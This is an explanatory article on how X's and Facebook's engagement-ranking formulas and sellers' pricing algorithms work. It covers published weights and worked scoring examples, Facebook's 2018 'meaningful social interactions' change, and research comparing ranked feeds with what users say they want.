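# How recommendation and pricing algorithms influence what people see, think and buy

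## How ranking and pricing algorithms work, and what they are told to maximise

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. These systems arrange the home feeds of Facebook, X, TikTok and YouTube and the lists of products in online shops. A pricing algorithm is software that sets or recommends prices from data on demand, costs, rivals or customers. Airlines, hotels and retailers have used pricing algorithms for decades, according to *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

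Ranking and pricing algorithms usually maximise a number. For a feed, this is typically some form of engagement, meaning recorded reactions to an item such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. For a price, it is revenue or profit. People who use a feed generally care about something else, such as keeping up with friends or knowing what is going on, but servers don't record that, so the feed maximises engagement instead. Engagement is then a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of the goal its designers or users care about.

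### One feed request, step by step

X, called Twitter until July 2023, has published parts of its ranking code, so its main feed, "For You", is a convenient example. Suppose that Ruth, who lives in a town where people are arguing over a plan to close the high street to cars, opens the app. Twitter described in 2023 what the app does next.

The system first selected about 1,500 candidate posts from hundreds of millions, on average half from accounts the user followed and half from other accounts. For followed accounts, a model estimated how likely the user was to interact with each author, and the system included more posts from authors with higher estimates. It found posts from other accounts mostly by similarity, placing users and posts in about 145,000 overlapping communities and looking for posts popular in the user's own communities.

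A neural network with about 48 million adjustable parameters then took in thousands of facts about each candidate post and estimated ten probabilities, such as the probability that Ruth would like it, reply to it or repost it. The system multiplied each probability by a weight, added up the results and sorted the posts by their totals. Filters removed some posts, and the last step added advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow. The whole process took under 1.5 seconds and ran about five billion times a day. Twitter continuously trained the network on users' reactions, so it learned partly from responses to posts that people saw because of its own earlier scores.

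The central step is one line of arithmetic:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability that this user will react to this post in a particular way, and each w is the weight on that reaction. The probabilities come from data, while people at the company choose the weights, which set the objective. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pointed out that the code Twitter released did not include the weights. The company had to publish them separately because it changed them so often. He thought this was the first time a major platform had published such a formula.

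*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reproduces the published weights for a simulation. They were 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. Two of Ruth's candidates might be a photograph of the high street in bloom and a post saying that anyone who backs the closure hates shopkeepers. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Reaction | Weight | Photograph: probability | Photograph: points | Provocation: probability | Provocation: points |
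|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.08 | 1.080 |
| Score | | | 0.305 | | 1.125 |

Ruth is six times as likely to like the photograph as the provocative post, but the provocative post still ranks far above it. The formula ignores the tone of replies, so a furious reply adds as much to a post's score as a friendly one.

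Some weights lowered a post's score. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a weight of −74 for negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", and −369 for a report. With those weights, the provocation ranks below the photograph once its predicted chance of "not interested" passes about 1.1 per cent, assuming the photograph gets no negative feedback. The same list gives a weight of 75 to a reply that the post's author then engages with. If the author of the provocation tends to argue back, a 2 per cent chance of that adds 1.5 points, more than everything else in the table.

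The weights multiply the predicted probability of each reaction, not the number of reactions a post has already received. A reply therefore carries 27 times the weight of a like, but one reply isn't worth 27 likes. Rare reactions need large weights to make much difference to the total.

### What X's later releases changed

X has since published several new versions of the code, keeping the weighted sum but changing much around it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release, about 615,000 lines, back from the finished timeline to see which parts run. In 2023 the code had multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a blue checkmark, by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. By 2025 those boosts had been removed or were in code that was never called. The ranking model now took an author's paid status as one input, and outsiders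 could not work out its effect. The code named 30 weights but gave each a default of 0.0, and X kept the real values elsewhere, so an auditor could see which reactions X predicted but not which ones raised a post's score.

In early 2026 X released a ranker adapted from Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. X still described the final score as a weighted combination of predicted reactions. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the release "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X partly addressed his complaint on 13 August 2026 by adding a file of working weights (Antipov, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, 2026). It withheld the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying spammers would exploit them (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts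 are ranked, filtered*).

The 2026 figures below come from JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and Mick's thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Both are amateur readings of the code made with AI help, so they deserve some caution. JOPR counts about 60 predicted reactions in the August version and Mick counts 31 scores in the later one, and it is unclear whether X cut the list or the two counted differently. The 2023 column also differs from an early account by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, which valued a reply at 27 reposts, double the figure here. Narayanan noted that Twitter altered the file once soon after release, which may explain the difference.

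| Reaction | 2023 | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | not given |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

Under the August weights, Ruth's provocation still scores higher than the photograph, but by much less, and it scores lower once the chance of a "not interested" response passes about 0.5 per cent. Other weights had increased. Copying a link to a post counted 20, as did replying to an original post from an account that the user followed and that followed back. Viewing time had also been added, at 0.004 for each predicted second. In 2023 Narayanan had welcomed its apparent absence, because people stare at many things they would never choose to share.

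The algorithm then adjusts the sum in several ways. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent of their score, as do replies and reposts from followed accounts. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent and a third 43.75 per cent. Bekavac and Mayer's careful audit found a 0.75 multiplier for posts from accounts the user does not follow among the 2025 code defaults, so at least that part of JOPR's reading has a precedent.

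### How pricing algorithms choose a price

Sellers rarely publish their pricing software, and it varies more than feed algorithms do, but four designs matter most. The CMA discusses them largely as possible ways for sellers to collude to keep prices up, though it stresses that using an algorithm to set prices is not a problem in itself.

The simplest pricing algorithm follows a fixed rule based on rivals' prices, such as matching the cheapest competitor or undercutting it by 1 per cent, but never going below cost plus a set margin. The algorithm doesn't maximise anything, because the seller has already decided which response is profitable. Rivals can predict such a rule, and this can weaken competition, because a seller gains no customers by cutting its price if others instantly match the cut. Sellers can also use this kind of software to carry out an explicit price-fixing agreement. In a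 2016 case, the CMA found that two sellers of posters on Amazon Marketplace had agreed not to undercut each other and had used pricing software to keep to the agreement.

Demand forecasting works more like the feed. A model estimates how many units will sell at each price, and the program picks the price with the highest expected profit. Suppose a shop has a unit cost of £4 and a forecast of 100 sales at £10, 80 at £12 and 55 at £14. The expected profits are £600, £640 and £550, so the program charges £12. The price changes as stock, season or demand changes the forecast. If the forecast is for an individual customer, the result is personalised pricing, in which the shop charges customers different prices for the same item based on data about them.

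A third design uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. The program tries a price, records the profit, shifts towards prices that have been profitable and occasionally tests another. Its owner has to tell it to maximise profit but does not have to supply a forecast. Because rivals respond to its prices, what it learns depends on what they do. Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high are now a research field of their own, in which the CMA sees no overall consensus yet.

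Competing sellers may all use the same outside pricing software. Each gives the provider its data, and the provider's program recommends or sets each seller's price. If the program uses one seller's confidential data to recommend prices to another, it can raise prices above competitive levels and increase the sellers' combined profit without the sellers communicating directly. UK law can treat this indirect exchange of information as illegal.

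### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

Profit is close to what a seller wants, so the main conflict in pricing is between seller and buyer. A short-run measure can still mislead, and the CMA warns that businesses may lose customers' trust if their prices fluctuate. Engagement is a rougher proxy than profit. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Replies, for example, may be a fair sign that a post is worth reading until a system starts ranking by them. An infuriating post can draw more replies than a good one, so a system that picks a few dozen posts out of 1,500 by replies will fill the top of the list with posts whose replies are a poor sign of their worth. Authors also notice which posts spread, and write more like them.

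X seems to have run into the second problem. According to Mick, in November 2026 it introduced labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and under its description of the reply label, predicted replies to a post with that label do not count in ranking. One switch is not in the public code, so it is not certain that the rule is in force.

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, and stated preferences, which are what people say when asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences, treating a reaction to a post as a sign that the user wanted to see it. If a user replies to a provocateur to call him an idiot, the system records the reply and raises its next prediction of engagement.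 Revealed and stated preferences can conflict. 404 Media reported on a study of X in which posts from followed accounts reflected the values users professed, while posts that the ranking was more likely to amplify tended to express opposing values.

### Exposure, behaviour, opinions and preferences

An algorithm can change four things about Ruth, and evidence about one of them often passes for evidence about another.

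Exposure is what appears on a user's screen. If X gives replies more weight in its ranking, she may see ten posts a day about the high street instead of one. But she may scroll past all ten without any change in what she thinks, wants or does.

Behaviour is what Ruth does, which includes writing posts as well as reading them. Suppose she notices that her sharper remarks about the closure reach more people, so she makes her next ones sharper. Her behaviour has changed, but her own feed, her view of the plan and what she wants from the app have not.

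Ruth's opinions are what she believes and how she judges people and proposals. Suppose her feed keeps showing her ten posts a day on the closure, half for and half against, and she never reacts to any. If one of them gives shop takings from a town that tried the same thing and persuades her to support the plan, a researcher counting posts or clicks would record no change. The feed can affect her opinions only through what it shows her, but her exposure as researchers usually count it has stayed the same. Opinions about people matter a good deal in research on feeds. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. If Ruth rates her own party at 75 degrees out of 100 and the other at 30, her gap is 45.

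Preferences are what Ruth wants. Perhaps she used to open the app for news of her friends but now opens it for the row about the high street, and says so when asked. That is a preference shift, even if the feed shows her no more of the row than before, she reacts no more often, and her opinion of the plan hasn't changed. It is the hardest of the four shifts to establish, because a log of clicks looks the same whether someone has acquired a new taste or is finally getting what they always liked.

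### How to read the evidence

Published code can show what a system maximises, but it reveals little about how the system affects people. For example, the checkmark boost multiplies a score by 2 or 4, but Narayanan pointed out that it does not multiply the author's audience by the same amount, because reach depends on the competing posts and on how users respond. Only a trial with the boost on for some accounts and off for others could establish the size of the effect.

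An audit of content compares what two rankings would show. Milli and colleagues collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking had picked for each participant, along with the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. The second list is a chronological feed, which doesn't rank posts by predicted engagement. Comparing the two lists measures exposure, but it can't show whether the posts changed anyone's mind. The team therefore also asked people how each post made them feel about their political opponents. Their answers record an immediate reaction. Finding out whether it lasts until the following week would take a second measurement.

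A study needs a fair comparison group to show that an algorithm changed people. Users who choose a ranked feed differ from those who avoid it in age, political interest and whom they follow. Emotional posts may get more reactions simply because many people follow emotional accounts. Randomly assigning users to feeds addresses this, because the groups then start out alike on average, and any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the feed. But if the ranking has changed what everyone on the platform writes, both groups read the result, and the comparison doesn't detect that effect.

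Researchers usually report the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of a measure across people. If the measure follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, 0.24 SD to about the 59th and 0.5 SD to about the 69th. If warmth towards the other party has an SD of 20 degrees, then 0.1 SD is 2 degrees. The meaning of an effect also depends on whose spread the unit describes. Milli and colleagues found 0.24 SD more hostility towards political opponents in the ranked posts, measured against the spread of ratings in the chronological feed. Shifting people's lasting dislike of the other party by 0.24 SD would be a different and much bigger effect.

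## Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook ranks posts with a weighted sum much like X's, but it kept its weights secret. Outsiders know some of them because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues later published many of the documents, with redactions, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. Several concern a change in January 2018, when the company, now called Meta, began ranking posts by a metric it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

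### Falling engagement and a new metric

People commented on, liked and reshared Facebook posts less and less through 2017, and for years they had been posting fewer photos and updates of their own. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported, based on internal documents, that the company feared users might eventually stop using Facebook. Its teams never determined why activity had fallen, but they suspected that professionally made video was partly responsible.

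Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, publicly gave a different reason for the change. He cited research suggesting that passively watching video was worse for people's wellbeing than interacting with friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. He may well have meant it, since the two motives are compatible. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

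Facebook set numerical weights for "meaningful" interactions in little more than a month. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, it surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. Facebook also used the results of experiments that had given some people extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts those people would write. The weights therefore reflected both what users valued and what was likely to make them post again.

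Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, thought this research was quite limited because Facebook did not seem to have asked about the content of posts or comments. The resulting points for the first half of 2018 were as follows.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) | 5 |
| Reshare with no text added | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
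| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Significant" meant containing at least five different words or other units of text or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a closeness figure of 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz give the same values for likes, reactions and comments but differ on event invitations, giving 5 points for a reply and 30 for an RSVP.

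### Two posts scored

Suppose that Ruth's friend Anna posts a photograph of her new allotment, and a campaign page posts that anyone who wants to close the high street to cars hates shopkeepers. In the invented counts below, only Anna's friends react to her photograph and only strangers react to the campaign page's post. I count the friends' reactions in full.

| Interaction | Photograph: number | Photograph: points | Provocation: number | Provocation: points |
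|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 100 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Emoji reaction | 20 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Reshare with no text | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Significant comment | 6 | 180 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Total | 126 | 380 | 120 | 1,480 |
| After the closeness multiplier | | 380 | | 444 |

The provocative post scores higher despite getting slightly fewer interactions and losing 70 per cent of its points because the people arguing are strangers. Most of its score comes from comments. This example counts past interactions, but Facebook ranked posts using predicted interactions, as X does.

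A component called "downstream MSI" also raised a post in Ruth's feed if Facebook's system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In a simplified version of the model, again with invented numbers, Ruth's own predicted reaction is worth 1 point for Anna's photograph and only 0.5 for the provocation. But there is a 2 per cent chance that she reshares the provocation, and if she does, the people it reaches will generate 100 points between them. That adds 2 points to the provocation's score. Anna's photograph gains almost nothing downstream, because few people who don't know her will care about her allotment. Ruth therefore sees the provocation first, by 2.5 points to about 1, because of how strangers are likely to react to it.

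### What Facebook's researchers found

The change helped the business. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Accounts differ on how it affected the time people spent there. Hagey and Horwitz reported that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cited a 2019 research note that listed time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, but in repeated surveys by Facebook in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

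Reshares were a particular worry. *The Case to Reform the Share Button, According to Facebook's Own Research* (Kantrowitz, 2021) describes a 2019 study in which Facebook's researchers found that people were four times as likely to see misinformation in a share of a share as in a typical post. Social Media Today reported that some 38 per cent of views of misinformation in link posts came after two reshares, and 65 per cent for photographs, compared with about 20 per cent of views of content from Pages, the accounts that organisations and public figures use.

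This is good evidence that misinformation travelled by long chains, but ranking may not be the whole explanation. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, a study of about a billion reshared posts from July 2020 to February 2021, also found that misinformation relied on long chains between users. It attributed this partly to moderation policies that mostly targeted Pages and Groups, which left person-to-person sharing as the easier route.

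Facebook staff argued for longer about the angry reaction. The company had counted every emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, and a staff member warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and abuse. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Some users clicked the angry face because they disliked a post, a use Zuckerberg had once suggested, but the system would then show them more posts like it.

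Angry was the rarest reaction, with 429 million clicks a week against 11 billion for love and 63 billion for likes. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that love therefore had far more influence on which posts Facebook promoted. That is probably right for the feed as a whole, but ranking compares individual posts, and a post that enraged people still gained five points from each angry click.

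Some of Facebook's safeguards also failed on posts with very high scores. The company could halve the score of a post that its systems judged harmful, which normally pushed it far down the feed. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that a few scored as high as a billion. Those posts stayed at the top even with their scores halved.

### Publishers and parties adapt

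People who depended on Facebook for an audience began adjusting at once. When the change was announced, SocialNewsDesk's *Facebook's News Feed Change and Your Newsroom* advised newsrooms to reply to readers' comments and choose stories people would share, noting that emotional stories tended to do better.

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain about which posts did well on the platform. BuzzFeed's "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 per cent in the first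 half of the year. But when a Facebook researcher investigated that November, they found that BuzzFeed links got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher then studied 13 other popular publishers and sites and concluded that the problem went well beyond BuzzFeed. A gripping story can attract both clicks and angry comments, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the comments brought the clicks.

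European political parties described a similar pressure to two Facebook researchers, who reported the conversations in April 2019. Some parties said they had changed policy positions to do better on the platform. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative because of the algorithm. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but "you use what works".

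Outside data only partly support the Polish claim. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, analysed the parties' public posts for a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). Negative posts became more likely to attract many shares after 2018. But Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, seemed to have turned more negative in 2015, after losing an election, and the main page of its rival Law and Justice became more positive after 2018. Batorski covered only official pages, and much of the attacking happened elsewhere. Facebook never named the party that gave the 80 per cent figure, so outsiders cannot check it against that party's posts.

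If the parties' account is even roughly right, Facebook's usual way of testing changes would have missed the problem. Before launch, the company tried three strengths of the MSI ranking on a subset of users. A party writes each post for all its followers, so it has little reason to change its tone while only a few of them have the new ranking. Once everyone has it, the party adapts, as Goodhart's law would predict, and even users who never react to political posts may see angrier ones.

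### The fixes

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. The company's integrity team, which works on the quality of content, later focused on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing its role for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led this work, proposed extending it to other posts, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

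Staff also designed measures for countries at risk of violence. In Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, they planned a month-long test that would slow posts moving quickly along reshare chains, demote anything reshared at least twice, or remove downstream MSI for all posts. None of these measures required software to recognise harmful content, which was useful where fact-checking and automated detection were limited. One employee noted that the evidence linking deep reshares to misinformation came only from the United States. A colleague replied that Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had seen less inflammatory content, but gave no figures.

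Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in stages. In 2018 it cut the value of every emoji reaction from five likes to four. In 2019 staff twice proposed valuing angry reactions less than others, and managers declined, at one point because they did not want to distinguish between emotions. In 2020 research showed that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions, and the company cut the value of every emoji reaction to 1.5 likes. That September it cut angry to zero and raised love and sad to two likes. Metz found that staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

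After Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. This is the best evidence in the documents that a weight affected what people saw, and it suggests that this fix, at least, did the company little harm. However, Merrill and Oremus give no effect sizes, and Facebook changed other weights in the same round. For instance, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had earned 15 points.

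If an angry reaction were worth nothing, a love reaction were worth 2 and every other weight stayed the same, the photograph in the invented example would score 320 points and the provocation 384. The provocation would still score higher because of its comments. Facebook began to address this in 2021, when it expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts and more to predicted negative feedback (Nieman Lab, 2021).

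Facebook then reduced the reach of news much more broadly. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) examined 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. Average reactions to their posts fell by about 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, a far larger change than in 2018, while reactions to 21 non-news pages rose. The outlets kept posting at a fairly steady rate, so a shortage of news doesn't explain the fall. Facebook stopped holding back political content in January 2025, and reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality outlets.

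### Meta's reply and the question of cause

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, responded to the 2021 reports by denying that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions". *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a Facebook memo to staff that autumn, argued that polarisation began rising in the United States decades before social media and has fallen in several countries where social media use is high. The memo added that people also share polarising material on iMessage and WhatsApp, which do not rank content.

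Those are good reasons to doubt that Facebook is the main cause of political division, though a long-standing division can still get worse. They don't refute the narrower claim by Facebook's own researchers that the 2018 weights helped angry and false posts spread and encouraged political parties to write them. Even according to the memo, the change made users more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views.

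The leaked documents are reliable evidence of the weights Facebook chose and the warnings its staff gave, but much weaker evidence of how far the 2018 change altered politics, because other things were happening at the same time. For example, Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43 per cent rise in the share of insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but it covers the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, when tempers would have been high however Facebook ranked posts. In the United States, Kevin Reuning and colleagues found that shares of posts by local Republican parties doubled relative to shares of posts by local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* quotes Reuning as cautioning that nobody can identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

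The published record also has gaps. Gizmodo, which released the ranking documents, called them fragmented and withheld two notes in the main series on MSI because they contained sensitive information. The reported findings cover what people saw, clicked and posted, but not whether their political opinions measurably changed. One employee, commenting on the report about European parties, wrote that they had watched their mother become polarised. Researchers looked for such effects across many users in experiments at Facebook during the 2020 election.

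## What Twitter's ranking showed people, compared with what they said they wanted

Facebook had asked its users which reactions they found meaningful, but apparently not which posts they wanted to see. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues went through posts one at a time with 806 American Twitter users, asking whether they wanted to see each one. Twitter published its ranking code about a month later, so the 2023 weights, which heavily favoured replies, were probably already in use during the survey.

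The audit compared ten ranked posts with ten from the chronological feed. On average, 2.35 posts appeared in both. A browser extension collected the ranked posts while hiding them from view. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, judging which emotions the author expressed and how the post made them feel. If they considered a post political, they also judged its leaning, whether its author was hostile to the opposing side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. Finally, for every post, they said whether they wanted to see others like it on Twitter. More than half took part at least twice, which gave Milli and colleagues 1,730 pairs of feeds.

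| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Partisanship of the post | +0.24 SD | – |
| Author's hostility to the other side | +0.24 SD | – |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD | – |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 SD | – |
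| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

Some of these effects look smaller when counted in posts. About 8.5 per cent of posts in the chronological feed were hostile to the other side, compared with 11.6 per cent in the ranked feed. That is an increase of over a third, but someone reading a hundred posts would see about three more hostile ones.

Readers felt slightly happier after seeing the ranked feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings partly on whether users come back.

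Overall, people wanted the posts in Twitter's ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. For political posts, they wanted the chronological ones more. They still wanted the ranked political posts on balance, with "yes" answers outnumbering "no" answers by about 47 percentage points, compared with about 52 points for political posts in the chronological feed.

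The participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and about 77 per cent leaned left. The month was also unusual because Elon Musk had recently bought the company. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the data using 188 right-leaning participants and 188 similar left-leaning ones. Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these people and the ranked feeds of 179. The ranked feed also made right-leaning accounts in general more visible, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for agitating content, verification and whether Musk had replied to or reposted the account. That is consistent with the ranking favouring provocation more than conservative politics, but some of the audit's results may be specific to Twitter under Musk.

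### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed. They took the 20 or so posts each person had rated, put the posts that person wanted at the top, followed by those they were indifferent to, and kept the first ten, breaking ties at random. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranked feed. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

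Almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Suppose Ruth supports closing the high street to cars and the shopkeepers there oppose it. Her feed would drop a post calling the supporters smug but keep one calling the shopkeepers greedy. It would seem calmer to her, but she would see less of the shopkeepers' case and just as much contempt for them. The researchers found no significant difference between Twitter's feed and the one based on what people said they wanted in how posts made people feel about either side.

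By contrast, earlier work on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference, in which case asking people to reflect won't remove it.

The result also depends on how the feed was built. There were only three possible answers, so many posts tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. They also had only about 20 posts to choose from, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. A platform has far more, and might find civil posts from the other side that Ruth would be glad to read.

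### Feeds and personal values

People can want to see a particular post even if it doesn't reflect what they care about in general. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of X that 404 Media reported on, compared feeds with users' values directly. In September and October 2024, the team recruited 715 active users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and a language model trained on human ratings identified the values expressed in posts.

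The researchers looked only at posts from accounts people followed and measured which ones X was more likely to include in the "For You" feed. This avoids a weakness of the 2023 audit, whose ranked feed also included posts from accounts people didn't follow.

The study measured fit with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the values in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between people's own values and those expressed by the accounts they followed was 0.30. The correlation between their own values and those X amplified was −0.15, a weak negative relationship that is far from a complete reversal. X gave more prominence to posts about rule-following, social stability and tradition, and less to posts about caring and dependability.

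The amplified posts matched Democrats' values less well than Republicans'. In a replication, the figure for Republicans turned slightly positive (0.04), while the figure for Democrats stayed negative (−0.20). The team also recorded what people did in the 24 hours after their feeds were collected.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
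| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, X treats the replies as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts, and they reply again. They stress that nobody has yet tested this explanation causally. The evidence is also thin. They analysed 961 reactions from 149 people, and only about 65 of the reactions (6.8 per cent) were replies. They also took the reply weight from the 2023 code, and X may have changed it by autumn 2024.

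People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values. These figures don't support the claim in Stanford's own account, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

A feed could rank posts by those values directly. In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that users could set weights on values and get feeds that reflected their choices. These feeds differed substantially from the engagement ranking. Epstein warned in the Stanford article that such feeds might do little more than echo personal tastes, much like the third feed in the 2023 audit.

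### How engagement can rise while a person is worse off

Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. If they were choosing carefully, that would suggest they preferred the ranked feed. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a party to show why they might not have preferred it. The host refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it, but the guest was hoping he would take it away.

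In their model, a person acts partly on impulse and partly on reflection. If a post appeals to impulse, the person moves straight on to the next. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app, allowing for the time that impulse will waste. The model treats the reflective side's judgement as what the person really wants.

Four quantities determine the outcome. The average value of a post, while the reflective side is still interested, is v. W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere. After each post there is a probability q that the reflective side still wants more, and a probability p that impulse takes over. If the person opens the app, then on average:

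posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts the person wants to read. The second covers the posts they read after they have had enough, each of which brings no benefit and takes up time worth W. If the expected net benefit is negative, the person doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1 for Ruth, and q is 0.9. She then wants ten posts on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the posts become more tempting. Its last row shows what happens if they instead hold her considered interest for longer.

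| Feed | p | q | Posts read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Too tempting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| More interesting, no more tempting | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, Ruth reads 40 per cent more and benefits 80 per cent less. Her sessions are longest at p = 5/6, when she reads 15 posts and gains nothing. Above that she would lose by visiting, so she stays away. At p = 0.9, for example, she would read 19 posts and lose 4. The platform sees engagement rise right up until she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only temptation changes, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

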